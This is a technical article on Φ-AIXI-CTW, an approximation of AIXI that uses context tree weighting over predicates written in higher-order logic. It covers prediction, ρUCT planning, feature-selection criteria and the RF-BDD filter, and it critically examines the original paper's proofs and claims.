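# Φ-AIXI-CTW: approximating AIXI with state features written in higher-order logic

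## AIXI and its first practical approximation

Φ-AIXI-CTW is a program that learns by trial and error how to act in an unknown environment. It describes its past with yes-or-no features written in a formal logic. Samuel Yang-Zhao, Tianyu Wang and Kee Siong Ng (2022), of the Australian National University, introduced it in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*. The name combines AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent that no computer can run, and CTW, a prediction algorithm from data compression that replaces AIXI's method of learning.

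The setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent and an environment take turns. In each cycle the agent chooses an action $a$, and the environment returns a percept $x$, which consists of an observation $o$ and a numerical reward $r$. The agent's only information is the history, which is the full sequence of actions and percepts so far. An environment is a rule that gives each possible next percept a probability, given the history and the latest action. The next percept may depend on something that happened a thousand cycles ago. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can up to some horizon.

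### The ideal agent

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a general solution to this problem. At time $t$, looking ahead as far as some later cycle $z$, AIXI takes the action

$$\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{x_t}\;\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{x_{t+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_z}\sum_{x_z}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_z)\,\sum_{\rho}\rho(x_{1:z}\mid a_{1:z})\,2^{-K(\rho)}$$

The last sum gives the prediction. In it, $\rho$ ranges over a model class $\mathcal{M}_U$ that includes every environment a computer program could simulate, and $K(\rho)$, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\rho$. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight. As the history grows, environments that gave a low probability to what happened lose weight relative to the others. The result is a Bayesian mixture, an average over all models in the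 class, weighted by simplicity and by fit to the history.

The alternating maxima and sums form an operation called expectimax, which plans backwards from the horizon. For each possible history up to the last cycle, it averages the total reward over the possible last percepts, chooses the action with the highest average, and carries that value one cycle back. The averages are weighted by the mixture's probabilities, so the plan takes the agent's uncertainty about its environment into account. AIXI will therefore take an action that brings no immediate reward if the information it gains should lead to more reward later.

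The case for predicting with a mixture rests on a theorem of Hutter's, which Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, prove in full. Let $\mu$ be the true environment and $\xi$ the mixture over a class $\mathcal{M}$, with prior weight $w_0^\rho$ on each model. Write $h_k$ for the history up to and including the action of cycle $k$, and $\mathbb{E}_\mu$ for an average over the histories that $\mu$ might produce. Then for every number of cycles $n$ and every sequence of actions, with $x$ running over the possible percepts,

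$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{x}\big(\mu(x\mid h_k)-\xi(x\mid h_k)\big)^2\;\le\;\min_{\rho\in\mathcal{M}}\big\{D_{1:n}(\mu\,\|\,\rho)-\ln w_0^\rho\big\}$$

The left side is the total squared error of the mixture's predictions, averaged over what the true environment $\mu$ might produce. The right side adds two terms for whichever model $\rho$ in the class makes their sum smallest. The first is $-\ln w_0^\rho$, which is larger for models with lower prior weight, and the second is the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ from $\mu$, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. To prove the bound, note that the mixture is a sum that contains $w_0^\rho\rho$ as one term, so it gives the data at least as much probability as that term does. Its divergence from $\mu$ therefore exceeds $\rho$'s by at most $-\ln w_0^\rho$. The total divergence is the sum of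 the divergences in each cycle, and each of these is at least as large as that cycle's squared error.

For AIXI in a computable environment, the right-hand side reduces to $K(\mu)\ln 2$. If the shortest program for the environment is 1,000 bits long, the total squared error stays below about 694, however long the agent runs.

This guarantee depends on the class containing a good model. If every model in the class diverges from the true environment at a steady rate, $D$ grows in proportion to $n$, and the theorem allows a constant error in every cycle. AIXI meets the condition by including every computable model, but that also makes it impossible to run. A working agent needs a smaller class, and the guarantee is then useful only if that class still contains a good model.

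### Prediction with context trees

Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, the first practical approximation of AIXI. They kept AIXI's division into prediction and planning but replaced each part with a version that a workstation can compute.

For prediction they used context tree weighting (CTW), which predicts a string of bits one bit at a time. Its building block is the prediction suffix tree, a decision tree that tests the last bit, then perhaps the one before it, and so on down to a leaf, which holds a probability that the next bit is 1. A small tree might have three leaves, for strings ending in 1, 10 and 00. If the leaf for 10 holds 0.3, then after 1110 the next bit has a 30% chance of being 1.

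The Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator computes each leaf's probabilities from counts. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones at a leaf, it gives the next bit probability $(b+\tfrac12)/(a+b+1)$ of being 1. This probability is 0.5 at an empty leaf and 0.875 after three ones and no zeros. Compressing $n$ bits with the KT predictions produces a file at most $\tfrac12\log_2 n+1$ bits longer than compressing them with the best fixed probability. *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) restates this bound from the original work on CTW.

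That leaves the shape of the tree, and here the numbers get out of hand quickly. There are 5 possible shapes of depth at most two, 677 of depth at most four and 458,330 of depth at most five. CTW averages over all of them, with smaller trees weighted more heavily, and it does so without ever listing them. It keeps one full binary tree of depth $D$ with a pair of counts at every node. Let KT stand for the probability that the KT estimator gives to all the bits that arrived in a node's context. The node's weighted probability is then

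$$P=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KT}+\tfrac12\,P_0\,P_1$$

where $P_0$ and $P_1$ belong to its two children. At depth $D$ there are no children, and $P$ is simply KT. Half the weight goes to the possibility that the true tree stops at this node and half to the possibility that it splits.

Writing out the case $D=2$ shows why this small formula covers every tree. Let $K$ be the KT probability of the whole string, $K_0$ that of the bits that followed a 0, $K_{10}$ that of the bits that followed 10, and so on. At the root,

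$$P=\tfrac12K+\tfrac12\big(\tfrac12K_0+\tfrac12K_{00}K_{10}\big)\big(\tfrac12K_1+\tfrac12K_{01}K_{11}\big)$$

This expands into five terms, one for each tree. The tree with no split gets weight ½ and the other four get ⅛ each. The formula expands into a weighted sum over all the trees at any depth. A new bit changes the counts only along a single path from the root to the bottom, so an update takes $D+1$ applications of the formula, although the number of trees grows roughly as a double exponential in $D$. CTW computes the average exactly, without sampling. To get the probability of a next bit, it divides the root's $P$ with that bit added by the root's $P$ without it.

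MC-AIXI-CTW encodes an agent's history in bits. The agent chooses its own actions and has no reason to predict them, so MC-AIXI-CTW uses the action bits as context without adding them to any count. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) described a shorter first version, which ran a single tree over all the percept bits. A single tree can fail to distinguish observation bits from reward bits. The full version has a chain of trees, one for each bit of the percept. The context of the $i$-th tree is the last $D+i-1$ bits, made up of the same $D$ bits of history that the first tree uses and the $i-1$ preceding bits of the present percept. Multiplying the trees' predictions gives the probability of the whole percept.

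### Planning by sampled futures

Full expectimax takes time that grows exponentially with the horizon, so MC-AIXI-CTW replaces it with ρUCT, a Monte Carlo tree search that simulates a limited number of futures. Each node $h$ in the search tree is a possible future history, with a visit count $T(h)$ and an average future reward $\hat V(h)$. One simulation goes as follows.

1. From the present history, the search picks an action. Untried actions come first. Once it has tried them all, it takes the action with the highest value of $\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$, where $m$ is the number of cycles left and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the smallest and largest possible rewards. The first term favours actions that have paid well and the second favours neglected ones, with the constant $C$ setting the balance.
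2. The search draws a percept, bit by bit, from the probabilities that the context trees give, and adds it to the imagined history. A history that has not come up before gets a new node.
3. These two steps repeat until the search arrives at a node it has never visited. From there it picks actions at random, still drawing percepts from the model, until it reaches the horizon.
4. The search adds up the rewards and updates the average and the count at every node along the path.

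During a simulation, the context trees also learn from the imagined percepts, because the agent would know more by that point. The program undoes those updates afterwards. When time runs out, the search returns the action with the best average. With unlimited simulations, the averages converge to the true expectimax values for the model. But a computer can only look a few cycles ahead, and gathering information rarely increases reward within such a short horizon, so the agent also acts at random some of the time while it learns.

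Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems, including mazes, noughts and crosses, a three-card poker game, and Tiger, in which the agent can listen for a tiger before opening one of two doors. The agent matched or beat two other learning agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, and came close to optimal play given enough search and enough experience (2,500 cycles in one maze, five million in poker). They also ran it on a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ underlying states, most of them hidden from the player. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

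The small problems test prediction better than they test planning. Replacing ρUCT with a cruder planner, which averages the rewards from random continuations of each first action, barely changed the average reward on most of them. The exception was an extended version of Tiger, where the agent must listen while seated and then stand up before opening a door. Its average reward there fell from 3.97 to −0.97 per cycle.

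### The limits of a window of recent bits

Every tree in MC-AIXI-CTW's model class depends on a fixed window of the last $D$ bits. The class therefore suits $n$-Markov environments, in which the next percept depends only on the current action and the last $n$ cycles. If such an environment has fixed rules and the window is deep enough, the total squared prediction error grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of cycles, and the error per cycle goes to zero. This guarantee doesn't extend to other environments. The window can also be short in practice. In the Pac-Man test, a cycle took 26 bits and $D$ was 96, so the window held three complete past cycles.

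Making the window deeper is hard because a suffix tree has to take the bits in order, starting with the latest. If only the twentieth bit back matters, a tree that uses it for every combination of the nineteen more recent bits needs $2^{19}$, or 524,288, separate nodes to test it, and has to learn the probabilities below each one from scratch. Veness and colleagues write that a problem which needs a large tree would require prohibitive amounts of experience, and that their agent could not realistically cope with real images or sound.

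The epidemic task on which Yang-Zhao and colleagues later tested their own agent shows how large the computation can become. Nobody ran MC-AIXI-CTW at this size, so the figures below are calculated. Each observation covers a network of 1,133 people, each of whom tests positive, tests negative or has an unknown status. Encoding each person's status takes two bits, so one observation takes 2,266 bits. The agent would need 2,266 trees for the observation alone. For its predictions to draw on one complete past observation, it would also need a context at least 2,266 bits deep, and slightly more with the action and reward bits. Processing each percept would then involve about 7.7 million tree nodes. A modest search of 500 simulations, each four cycles long, would involve about 15 billion node visits for a single decision.

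Lack of data would probably be a bigger problem than the amount of computation. A particular string of 2,266 bits will almost never occur twice, so the deep nodes would hold hardly any counts. The predictions would therefore depend on the shallow nodes, which cover only the few people whose data happens to be next to the predicted bit in the encoding. A controller would more likely need the share of the network that is testing positive, which no small suffix tree over raw bits can express.

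Several extensions of CTW ease parts of the problem. Context tree switching (Veness and colleagues, 2011) changes the weighting formula so that the preferred model can change as data arrive, and it covers a strictly larger class of models with the same asymptotic complexity. *Partition Tree Weighting* (Veness, White and colleagues, 2012) handles sources whose statistics change from time to time by averaging over ways of dividing the data into stable stretches. *Bayesian Learning of Recursively Factored Environments* (Bellemare, Veness and Bowling, 2013) breaks the prediction of large observations into smaller problems. *Skip Context Tree Switching* (Bellemare, Veness and Talvitie, 2014) addresses the twentieth-bit difficulty most directly, using trees that can skip a limited number of contiguous stretches of the context. *Dynamic-Depth Context Tree Weighting* (Messias and Whiteson, 2017)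 limits the tree's size rather than its depth and grows the tree only where extra depth improves prediction.

Phuong Nguyen, Peter Sunehag and Hutter had meanwhile combined context trees with feature reinforcement learning, or ΦMDP, which looks for a single map from histories to states that turns the problem into a Markov decision process. In such a process, the current state and action suffice to predict the next state and reward. *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2011) used a randomised procedure to search for a good context tree. The same team's follow-up, *Context Tree Maximizing* (2012), computes the best tree directly and uses Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each state, in place of tree search. It found policies as good as MC-AIXI-CTW's on six problems, including Pac-Man, in about a tenth of the time. More recently, *A Model-Free Universal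 AI* (2026) described an agent that has no model of the environment and applies a Bayesian mixture to predictions of its own future reward.

Yang-Zhao and colleagues describe their direction as "orthogonal" to the CTW extensions. They let a node of the tree test any predicate, meaning any function that takes the whole history and returns true or false, instead of a bit at some position in the recent past. Veness and colleagues, including Ng, sketched this idea as future work in 2010 and noted that CTW would keep its speed, since the weighting formula requires only that each node have two branches. They did not work out which predicates an agent should have, or how it should choose among a large number of them.

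## Writing and selecting features of the history

Yang-Zhao and colleagues let a designer write predicates in a formal logic that can express almost any test of the history. This produces far more predicates than the agent can learn with, so a filter keeps only those that help distinguish rewards.

### A language for predicates

Expressions in the logic are terms of the λ-calculus, a notation for functions that underlies programming languages such as Haskell. For example, $\lambda x.\,x+1$ is the function that adds one to its argument. Every term has a type, and a predicate's type is "function from histories to true or false". Types may contain variables, which makes them polymorphic, so the designer can write a single function that counts the items in any type of list.

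The agent also has a background theory $\Gamma$, a set of equations and implications that it takes to be true. In the epidemic task, $\Gamma$ contains the network of contacts between people, exactly or approximately, and the general form of the disease model without its parameters. To test a predicate $p$ on a history $h$, the agent checks whether $p(h)$ follows from the theory, written $\Gamma\vdash p(h)$. One part of the reasoning system uses the equations to simplify expressions to a value, much as a computer runs a program, and the other part is a theorem prover. Lloyd (2007), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning in Modal Higher-order Logic*, described a modal and probabilistic version of such a logic and proved its reasoning system sound, meaning that it derives only what follows from its assumptions. Those assumptions can still be wrong, for example if the network in $\Gamma$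 is out of date.

One of the epidemic predicates looks like this:

$$\text{NaiveInfectionRate}_{t,\nu}\circ\text{Encode}_5\circ\text{Bit}_i\circ(=1)$$

The sign $\circ$ joins functions, and here they run from left to right.

1. NaiveInfectionRate takes the history and returns the observed infection rate in a group of people $\nu$ at time $t$, plus an allowance for those whose status is unknown.
2. Encode₅ divides the range of possible rates into 32 equal buckets and returns the number of the right bucket in binary.
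3. Bit picks out the $i$-th binary digit.
4. The last function returns true if that digit is 1.

Suppose the range runs from 0 to 1 and the rate is 0.30. It falls into bucket 9, counting from 0, which is 01001 in binary. The first digit shows that the rate is below a half. The last digit is useful only together with the digits before it, because it alternates between neighbouring buckets, each about 0.03 wide. For example, it is 1 at a rate of 0.30 and 0 at 0.32.

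The logic is higher-order because its functions can take other functions as arguments, which first-order logic does not allow. For example, $\circ$ takes two functions and returns a third. A predicate can also represent the set of things for which it is true. A designer can therefore write one function for the infection rate and apply it to any group, such as the 20% of people in the network with the highest betweenness centrality (a measure of how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others).

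The designer produces predicates in bulk by writing a predicate rewrite system, a set of rules for building longer predicates from simpler ones. The rules determine which predicates can be generated. The epidemic task started with 1,489 predicates. Of these, 1,326 describe the agent's past actions, such as how often it recently took a certain action, and the other 163 describe the infection rate or the reward.

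Announcing the work of Yang-Zhao and colleagues, Ng wrote that they had extended the model class to "essentially all (efficiently) computable functions", though this created a difficult feature-selection problem. This is a fair description of the language, because the equations in $\Gamma$ can define a function in terms of itself, and the λ-calculus with recursion can express anything computable. One predicate in the smaller tests checks whether the number of cycles so far is a multiple of some number $j$. No window of recent bits could reveal this if every observation looked the same.

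The remark does not hold for any particular agent, because each one starts with a finite list of predicates. With 1,489 predicates, an agent can distinguish at most $2^{1489}$ classes of history, and two histories that agree on every predicate will look the same to it however long it runs. In *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023) acknowledge that all earlier approximations of AIXI, including their own, have a finite model class fixed in advance, which they call "an irreducible source of error". Φ-AIXI-CTW also can't revise its features after the initial selection. So the designer's list and the method of choosing from it matter a great deal. The choice of logic matters less, and Yang-Zhao and colleagues say that another formal logic would serve their argument equally well.

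### What makes a good set of features

A set of predicates defines a state abstraction, a map $\phi$ from histories to states:

$$\phi(h)=(p_1(h),\dots,p_n(h))$$

With $n$ predicates there are up to $2^n$ states. If the true environment is $\rho$, the probability of moving to state $s'$ with reward $r$ is the total probability of all the observations that lead there:

$$\rho_\phi(s',r\mid h,a)=\sum_{o\,:\,\phi(haor)=s'}\rho(or\mid ha)$$

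The right-hand side still depends on the whole history $h$. Two histories that $\phi$ maps to the same state can have different futures, and then the states do not form a Markov decision process. A good $\phi$ removes most of this dependence without creating more states than the agent can learn about.

Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to score this trade-off, which Yang-Zhao and colleagues call $Cost_M$:

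$$Cost_M(n,\phi)=CL(s_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})+CL(r_{1:n}\mid s_{1:n},a_{1:n})+CL(\phi)$$

$CL$ is a code length, the number of bits needed to encode something efficiently. An event of probability $p$ takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a sequence the model predicts well has a short code. Hutter also adds about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits for each probability the model has to estimate from $n$ data points. The three terms cover the states, the rewards given the states, and the map itself. If $\phi$ puts every history into one state, the states take no bits to encode, but the map loses any pattern in the rewards. If it gives every history its own state, no state ever recurs, so the model has nothing to learn from.

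Hutter illustrates this with a series of coin flips, where the reward is twice the previous flip plus the latest one. The right state is therefore the last two flips. After 100 cycles, Hutter's formulas give a code length of about 210 bits for a map that remembers no flips, 223 for one flip, 156 for two and 246 for three.

The trouble is that the first term charges for everything unpredictable about the states, whether or not it has anything to do with reward. Hutter noted in the same article that this probably penalises large state spaces too heavily. Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2014), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the approach's first five years, made a related complaint: the need to predict irrelevant features can lead the search astray and produce maps much larger than necessary. Yang-Zhao and colleagues drop the term altogether:

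$$Cost_M^0(n,\phi)=CL(r_{1:n}\mid s_{1:n},a_{1:n})+CL(\phi)$$

They justify this with a small example. An environment has two observations, and at each step the observation stays the same with probability 0.9. When it changes, the agent receives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1. At all other times the reward is 0. One map records whether the observation has just changed, and the other puts everything into a single state. In the long run, they cost this many bits per step:

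| Map | States | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the observation changed? | 0.469 | 0.047 | 0.516 |
| Single state | 0 | 0.081 | 0.081 |

$Cost_M$ favours the single state, although it says nothing about when rewards come. On rewards alone the order reverses.

The example is weaker than it looks because actions have no effect in this environment. Every policy earns the same reward, so the wrong map worsens the agent's predictions but not its behaviour. The better predictions also come too late to use, because the informative map depends on the current observation, which arrives in the same percept as the reward. One step earlier, the chance of a reward is 1% under either map.

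Hutter's remedy was a second criterion, ICost, which codes only the rewards and averages over the state sequences that might have led to them, instead of treating the states as known. In this example, both maps need 0.081 bits per step under ICost. It favours the single-state map because that map has fewer probabilities to estimate, so by this criterion $Cost_M$ selected the right map.

Nguyen and colleagues had used a milder option, giving the state code a weight $\alpha$ and the reward code a weight $1-\alpha$. They recommended a small $\alpha$ when data are limited. In the example, any $\alpha$ below about 0.067 reverses the choice.

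Dropping the state term completely also has a drawback, which an invented example can show. An agent stands in a hall with two doors and a light. If the light is green, the left door leads to a treasure room and the right door to an empty one. If it is red, the rooms are swapped. Going through a door earns no reward. On the next step, whatever the agent does, it receives a reward of 1 if it is in the treasure room and 0 if it is in the empty one, and returns to the hall. The light keeps its colour nine times out of ten.

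The three predicates are whether the agent is in the hall, whether it is in the treasure room, and whether the light was green when the agent last saw it. The treasure-room predicate alone predicts every reward, so $Cost_M^0$ selects it and discards the other two. An agent with only that predicate cannot tell which door to pick and finds the treasure half the time, though it could find it every time if it also knew the colour of the light.

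Minimizing the full $Cost_M$ would have kept the light. If the agent picks doors at random while it gathers data, coding the states under a map with the hall and treasure-room predicates takes 1 bit per round trip, because either room is equally likely to be behind the door. Adding the light makes the room predictable and leaves only 0.47 bits, for the light's occasional changes. In this case the state term keeps a feature that matters only for reaching a later reward.

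*Feature Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Hutter, 2008) has an example with a similar structure. A robot looks after two rooms and receives a reward for each clean room and a penalty for moving or cleaning. The reward formula uses only the time since each room was last cleaned and whether the robot acted. It leaves out the robot's location, although the location determines which room gets cleaned.

A criterion could also score a map by how well it predicts the value of actions, including later rewards. Daswani and colleagues describe one that uses Q-learning errors. Under this criterion, the light would count as useful, because the better door in the hall depends on the light's colour. Yang-Zhao and colleagues considered only immediate rewards.

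### RF-BDD

Scoring every subset of 1,489 predicates is infeasible, even with the simpler criterion. Yang-Zhao and colleagues instead filter the list with a method they call Random Forest–Binary Decision Diagram (RF-BDD). It looks for predicates that separate the situations where a given reward is likely from those where it isn't.

Write $r^c$ for "any reward other than $r$". A map is $D$-sharp if, for every reward $r$, there is some state $s$ and action $a$ with

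$$\frac{p_\phi(r\mid s,a)}{p_\phi(r^c\mid s,a)}\ge D$$

The threshold $D$ must be higher than the overall odds of the reward, $p_\phi(r)/p_\phi(r^c)$. (As printed, the definition of $p_\phi(r)$ adds up the probabilities for all states and actions without weighting them by how often they occur.)

Tying $D$ to the overall odds helps when rewards are rare. Suppose a reward arrives in 1% of all cycles, but in 20% of the cycles where some predicate is true. A classifier that always picks the most likely outcome would predict "no reward" whether or not the predicate is true, so the predicate would seem useless. The odds of a reward are about 0.01 overall and 0.25 when the predicate is true, so a threshold of 0.1 separates them.

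For each reward, the method then builds a decision rule from the frequencies in the data. The rule outputs 1 for a state and action if the odds of that reward are above $D$, and 0 otherwise. A predicate is redundant if removing it never changes the rule's output.

To find redundant predicates, Yang-Zhao and colleagues represent each rule as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a tree of yes-or-no tests that a program then reduces. Their example is a function of three variables that equals 1 when $x_1$ and $x_3$ are both 1. Its values for the inputs 000 to 111, in order, form the truth table 00000101. The two halves of the table, 0000 and 0101, differ, so the test of $x_1$ at the top has to stay. If $x_1$ is 0, the answer is 0 whatever the values of $x_2$ and $x_3$. If $x_1$ is 1, the remaining table is 0101, whose halves are both 01. The test of $x_2$ makes no difference, so the program removes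 it, leaving only $x_1$ and $x_3$. Yang-Zhao and colleagues prove that a reduced diagram never contains a redundant predicate.

RF-BDD applies this to many small random subsets of the predicates. A predicate's retention rate is the fraction of the subsets containing it in which it survives the reduction. For each reward, the method selects the predicates whose rate is above a threshold, and it then combines the sets for all the rewards. Φ-BCTW computes a Bayesian mixture over the models that the selected predicates define.

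### Does the order of the tests matter?

Yang-Zhao and colleagues use random subsets because, they write, a poor variable order makes the diagram keep more features than necessary. This is not correct for a fully specified function, because its reduced diagram contains exactly the variables that the function depends on, whatever their order. If the diagram contains a test of $x_j$, the two branches below it compute different functions, so changing $x_j$ changes the answer for some input. If it contains no such test, the answer can't depend on $x_j$.

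The order in which a reduced diagram tests variables can affect its size. For the function "$x_1$ and $x_2$, or $x_3$ and $x_4$, or $x_5$ and $x_6$", the diagram has 6 tests if each pair stays together and 14 if $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_5$ all come first, but both versions test all six variables.

The claim may still be true of the program they ran, because a rule built from data is often not fully specified. Eight predicates give 256 possible states, which makes 2,816 combinations with the epidemic task's 11 actions. Many of these will never occur, and some are impossible, such as those with a state in which the last action was both to vaccinate and to do nothing. When a combination never occurs, its odds are zero divided by zero, and Yang-Zhao and colleagues don't say what the rule should give.

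Suppose two predicates always agree in the data, and the rule gives 1 when both are true and 0 when both are false. If the program fills the two missing entries with 0, the truth table is 0001 and both predicates stay, whatever their order. If it leaves the missing entries free to be 0 or 1, either predicate is enough to determine the output, and which one survives may well depend on the order. Filling in zeros can also make an irrelevant predicate look relevant. If $x_1$ alone determines the reward but $x_1$ and $x_2$ have never been true together, the zero filled in for that case makes the rule seem to depend on $x_2$.

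Sparse data causes similar errors. A combination that has come up only once gives odds of either zero or infinity, and a single wrong entry is enough to keep a useless predicate from being removed. The theorem about reduced diagrams doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the estimated rule, including its errors.

Using subsets keeps the truth tables small enough to store. A table for 8 predicates has 256 entries for each action, while one for all 1,489 would never fit in any computer. But in the main epidemic experiments, RF-BDD used only 500 subsets of 8 predicates each. Assuming uniform draws, a predicate appears in $500\times 8/1489\approx 2.7$ subsets on average. The chance that it appears in none is $(1-8/1489)^{500}$, or about 7%, so the method would have dropped roughly 100 predicates without testing them. It would have tested another 18% only once.

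Yang-Zhao and colleagues report a threshold of 0.9 but don't specify whether it applies to the retention rate or the odds. If it is the retention rate, a predicate with two or three tests must be retained in all of them.

Combinations of predicates are much less likely to be sampled than single predicates. Any particular pair has only about a 1.3% chance of ever appearing in the same subset. This is a problem for predicates that are informative only together, such as the last binary digit of an infection rate and the digits before it. The light in the hall is another example. It predicts the reward when combined with a record of which door the agent took, so it could in principle be selected if a random subset contained both of these but not the treasure-room predicate. With 1,489 predicates in the list, that would rarely happen. Near-duplicates improve the odds somewhat, since several pairs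 may carry the same information.

In practice the filter kept few predicates, between 23 and 34 in each epidemic experiment that used it. Yang-Zhao and colleagues say the resulting model approximately minimises $Cost_M^0$ over the original list, but they prove no bound on how far its cost may be from the minimum.

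## Learning and planning over the selected features

The agent treats the values of the selected predicates as the state of its world. It learns how these states and the rewards follow from one another and uses what it has learned to plan.

### One cycle of the agent

With 34 predicates, the most that the filter kept in any epidemic experiment, a cycle goes as follows.

1. The agent evaluates the predicates on its history. The answers form a string of 34 bits, the current state $s_{t-1}$.
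2. ρUCT simulates possible futures. To try an action, it appends the action's bits to the state's bits (four are enough for the epidemic task's 11 actions) and draws the next state and reward from the model, one bit at a time.
3. The agent takes the action with the best estimated value, or occasionally a random one, and receives a percept. It adds both to the history and evaluates the predicates again, which gives the new state $s_t$.
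4. For each bit of the new state and the reward, a separate context tree updates its counts.

The model in steps 2 and 4 is Φ-BCTW, where the B stands for "binarized". Its trees form a chain, as in MC-AIXI-CTW. The first tree predicts the first bit of the new state from the 38 bits of the old state and the action. The reward bits come last, so the trees that predict them can also use the whole new state.

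Yang-Zhao and colleagues don't give the number of reward bits, but 15 would cover every possible reward in the epidemic task. With 15 reward bits, there are 49 trees, and processing a percept involves about 3,100 tree nodes, compared with about 7.7 million for MC-AIXI-CTW on the raw observations. This count excludes the extra time needed to evaluate the predicates.

### Averaging over trees of predicates

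Write $y$ for the bits of the new state and reward together, $y_l$ for the $l$-th of them and $y_{<l}$ for those before it. The context of the $l$-th tree is $c_l=[s_{t-1}a_t]\,y_{<l}$, where the square brackets mean "the bits of". Φ-BCTW predicts

$$\hat P(y_l\mid c_l)=\sum_{T\in\mathcal{T}_{d+l-1}} w(T)\,\hat P(y_l\mid T(c_l))$$

Here $d$ is the number of bits in the old state and action, $\mathcal{T}_{d+l-1}$ is the set of trees with at most $d+l-1$ levels of tests, and $T(c_l)$ is the leaf of $T$ that the context leads to. The posterior weight $w(T)$ is the tree's prior weight multiplied by the probability it assigned to the past data, rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1.

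In Φ-AIXI-CTW, the tree nodes test predicates and action bits instead of the recent raw bits used in MC-AIXI-CTW, and the trees predict the next values of the predicates instead of the next observation. The KT estimator still supplies the probabilities, and the prior and the recursion that averages over the trees are unchanged. The prior of a tree $T$ is $2^{-\gamma(T)}$, where $\gamma(T)$ is the length of a code that describes the tree's shape. The code has one bit for each test and one for each leaf that is not at the maximum depth.

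A model with a single predicate $p$ has two possible trees, one that splits on $p$ and one that doesn't, each with prior weight ½. Suppose the agent has seen six bits, three ones when $p$ was true and three zeros when it was false.

| | Tree that splits on $p$ | Tree without a split |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the six bits | 0.3125² ≈ 0.0977 | 0.0049 |
| Posterior weight | 20/21 | 1/21 |
| Probability that the next bit is 1 if $p$ is true | 7/8 | 1/2 |

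The mixture gives $\tfrac{20}{21}\cdot\tfrac78+\tfrac1{21}\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac67$. The program gets the same result without computing the posterior weights. At the root, the recursion gives the six bits a probability of 0.0513, and 0.0439 with another 1 added. Dividing the second probability by the first gives 6/7.

The prediction formula printed in Yang-Zhao and colleagues' paper uses the prior weight $2^{-\gamma(T)}$ where it should use the posterior weight $w(T)$. In the example, this would give 11/16 instead of 6/7. Even if the pattern continued forever, the prediction would never rise above 3/4, because half the weight would stay on the tree that ignores $p$. The recursion uses the posterior weights automatically, so the mistake is probably only in the notation.

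Their Proposition 1 states what the whole chain of trees computes:

$$\xi(sr_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})=\sum_{T\in\mathcal{T}_d\times\cdots\times\mathcal{T}_{d+k-1}}2^{-\Gamma(T)}\,\hat P(sr_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n},T)$$

Now $T$ is a list of $k$ trees, one for each bit, and $\Gamma(T)$ is the sum of their code lengths. The proposition is correct for the recursion, but the printed proof starts from the prior-weight formula and then swaps a product over cycles with a sum over trees, which isn't valid. *Bayesian Context Trees* (2020) proves that the probability at the root of a CTW tree is exactly the weighted sum over all the trees it covers. Multiplying $k$ such sums and expanding the product gives one term for every list of trees.

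Yang-Zhao and colleagues also describe Φ-BCTW as optimising $Cost_M^0$, the criterion that scores a set of features by reward prediction alone. This makes sense for the reward trees. Each has its own prior and data, so the trees with the most weight are those with the shortest combined code for the tree and the rewards. But planning also requires the next state, so the other trees must still predict every selected predicate. Features that are hard to predict are not penalised under $Cost_M^0$, but they add noise to the simulations.

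### Exact averages and reward errors

The average in Proposition 1 is exact because it includes every tree rather than a sample. Any tree either stops at its root or splits into two smaller trees, so the count for each depth is one more than the square of the previous count. *Context Tree Prior Distributions based on Node Weighting with exact Bayes Factors* (2026) states this rule in general form. There are about $1.4\times10^{181}$ trees for ten levels of tests, and for 38 levels the count has about 49 billion digits.

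An exact average can still be a poor description of the world. Suppose a reward of 1 arrives every third cycle and none of the agent's predicates can count cycles. The model settles on a probability of 1/3 for that reward in every cycle, although the rewards are perfectly predictable. Its squared error, summed over the two possible rewards, averages 4/9 per cycle however long the agent runs.

Theorem 3 of Yang-Zhao and colleagues adapts Hutter's bound on prediction errors to rewards. For any fixed sequence of actions and observations,

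$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{r}\big(\mu(r\mid h_k o_k)-\xi(r\mid h_k o_k)\big)^2\;\le\;\min_{\rho\in\mathcal{M}}\big\{D_{1:n}(\mu\,\|\,\rho)-\ln w_0^\rho\big\}$$

Here $k$ counts cycles, as in Hutter's bound, but $\mathbb{E}_\mu$ averages only over the rewards. The bound is strong when the predicates are right. For example, if the reward is 0 or 1 and its probability depends only on the first two predicates that the reward tree tests, the matching tree has four leaves and a code of 7 bits. Over 100,000 cycles, the KT estimators at its leaves add at most about 33 bits. The total squared error is then at most about 28, or less than 0.0003 per cycle. If no model in the class is good, as with the reward on every third cycle, the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

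The prediction the theorem covers is also easy, because the observation $o_k$ is already known. A planner has to predict the next state first, and the theorem does not bound the errors in that prediction. The agent in the hall with two doors could meet the bound with the treasure-room predicate alone and still not know which door to take.

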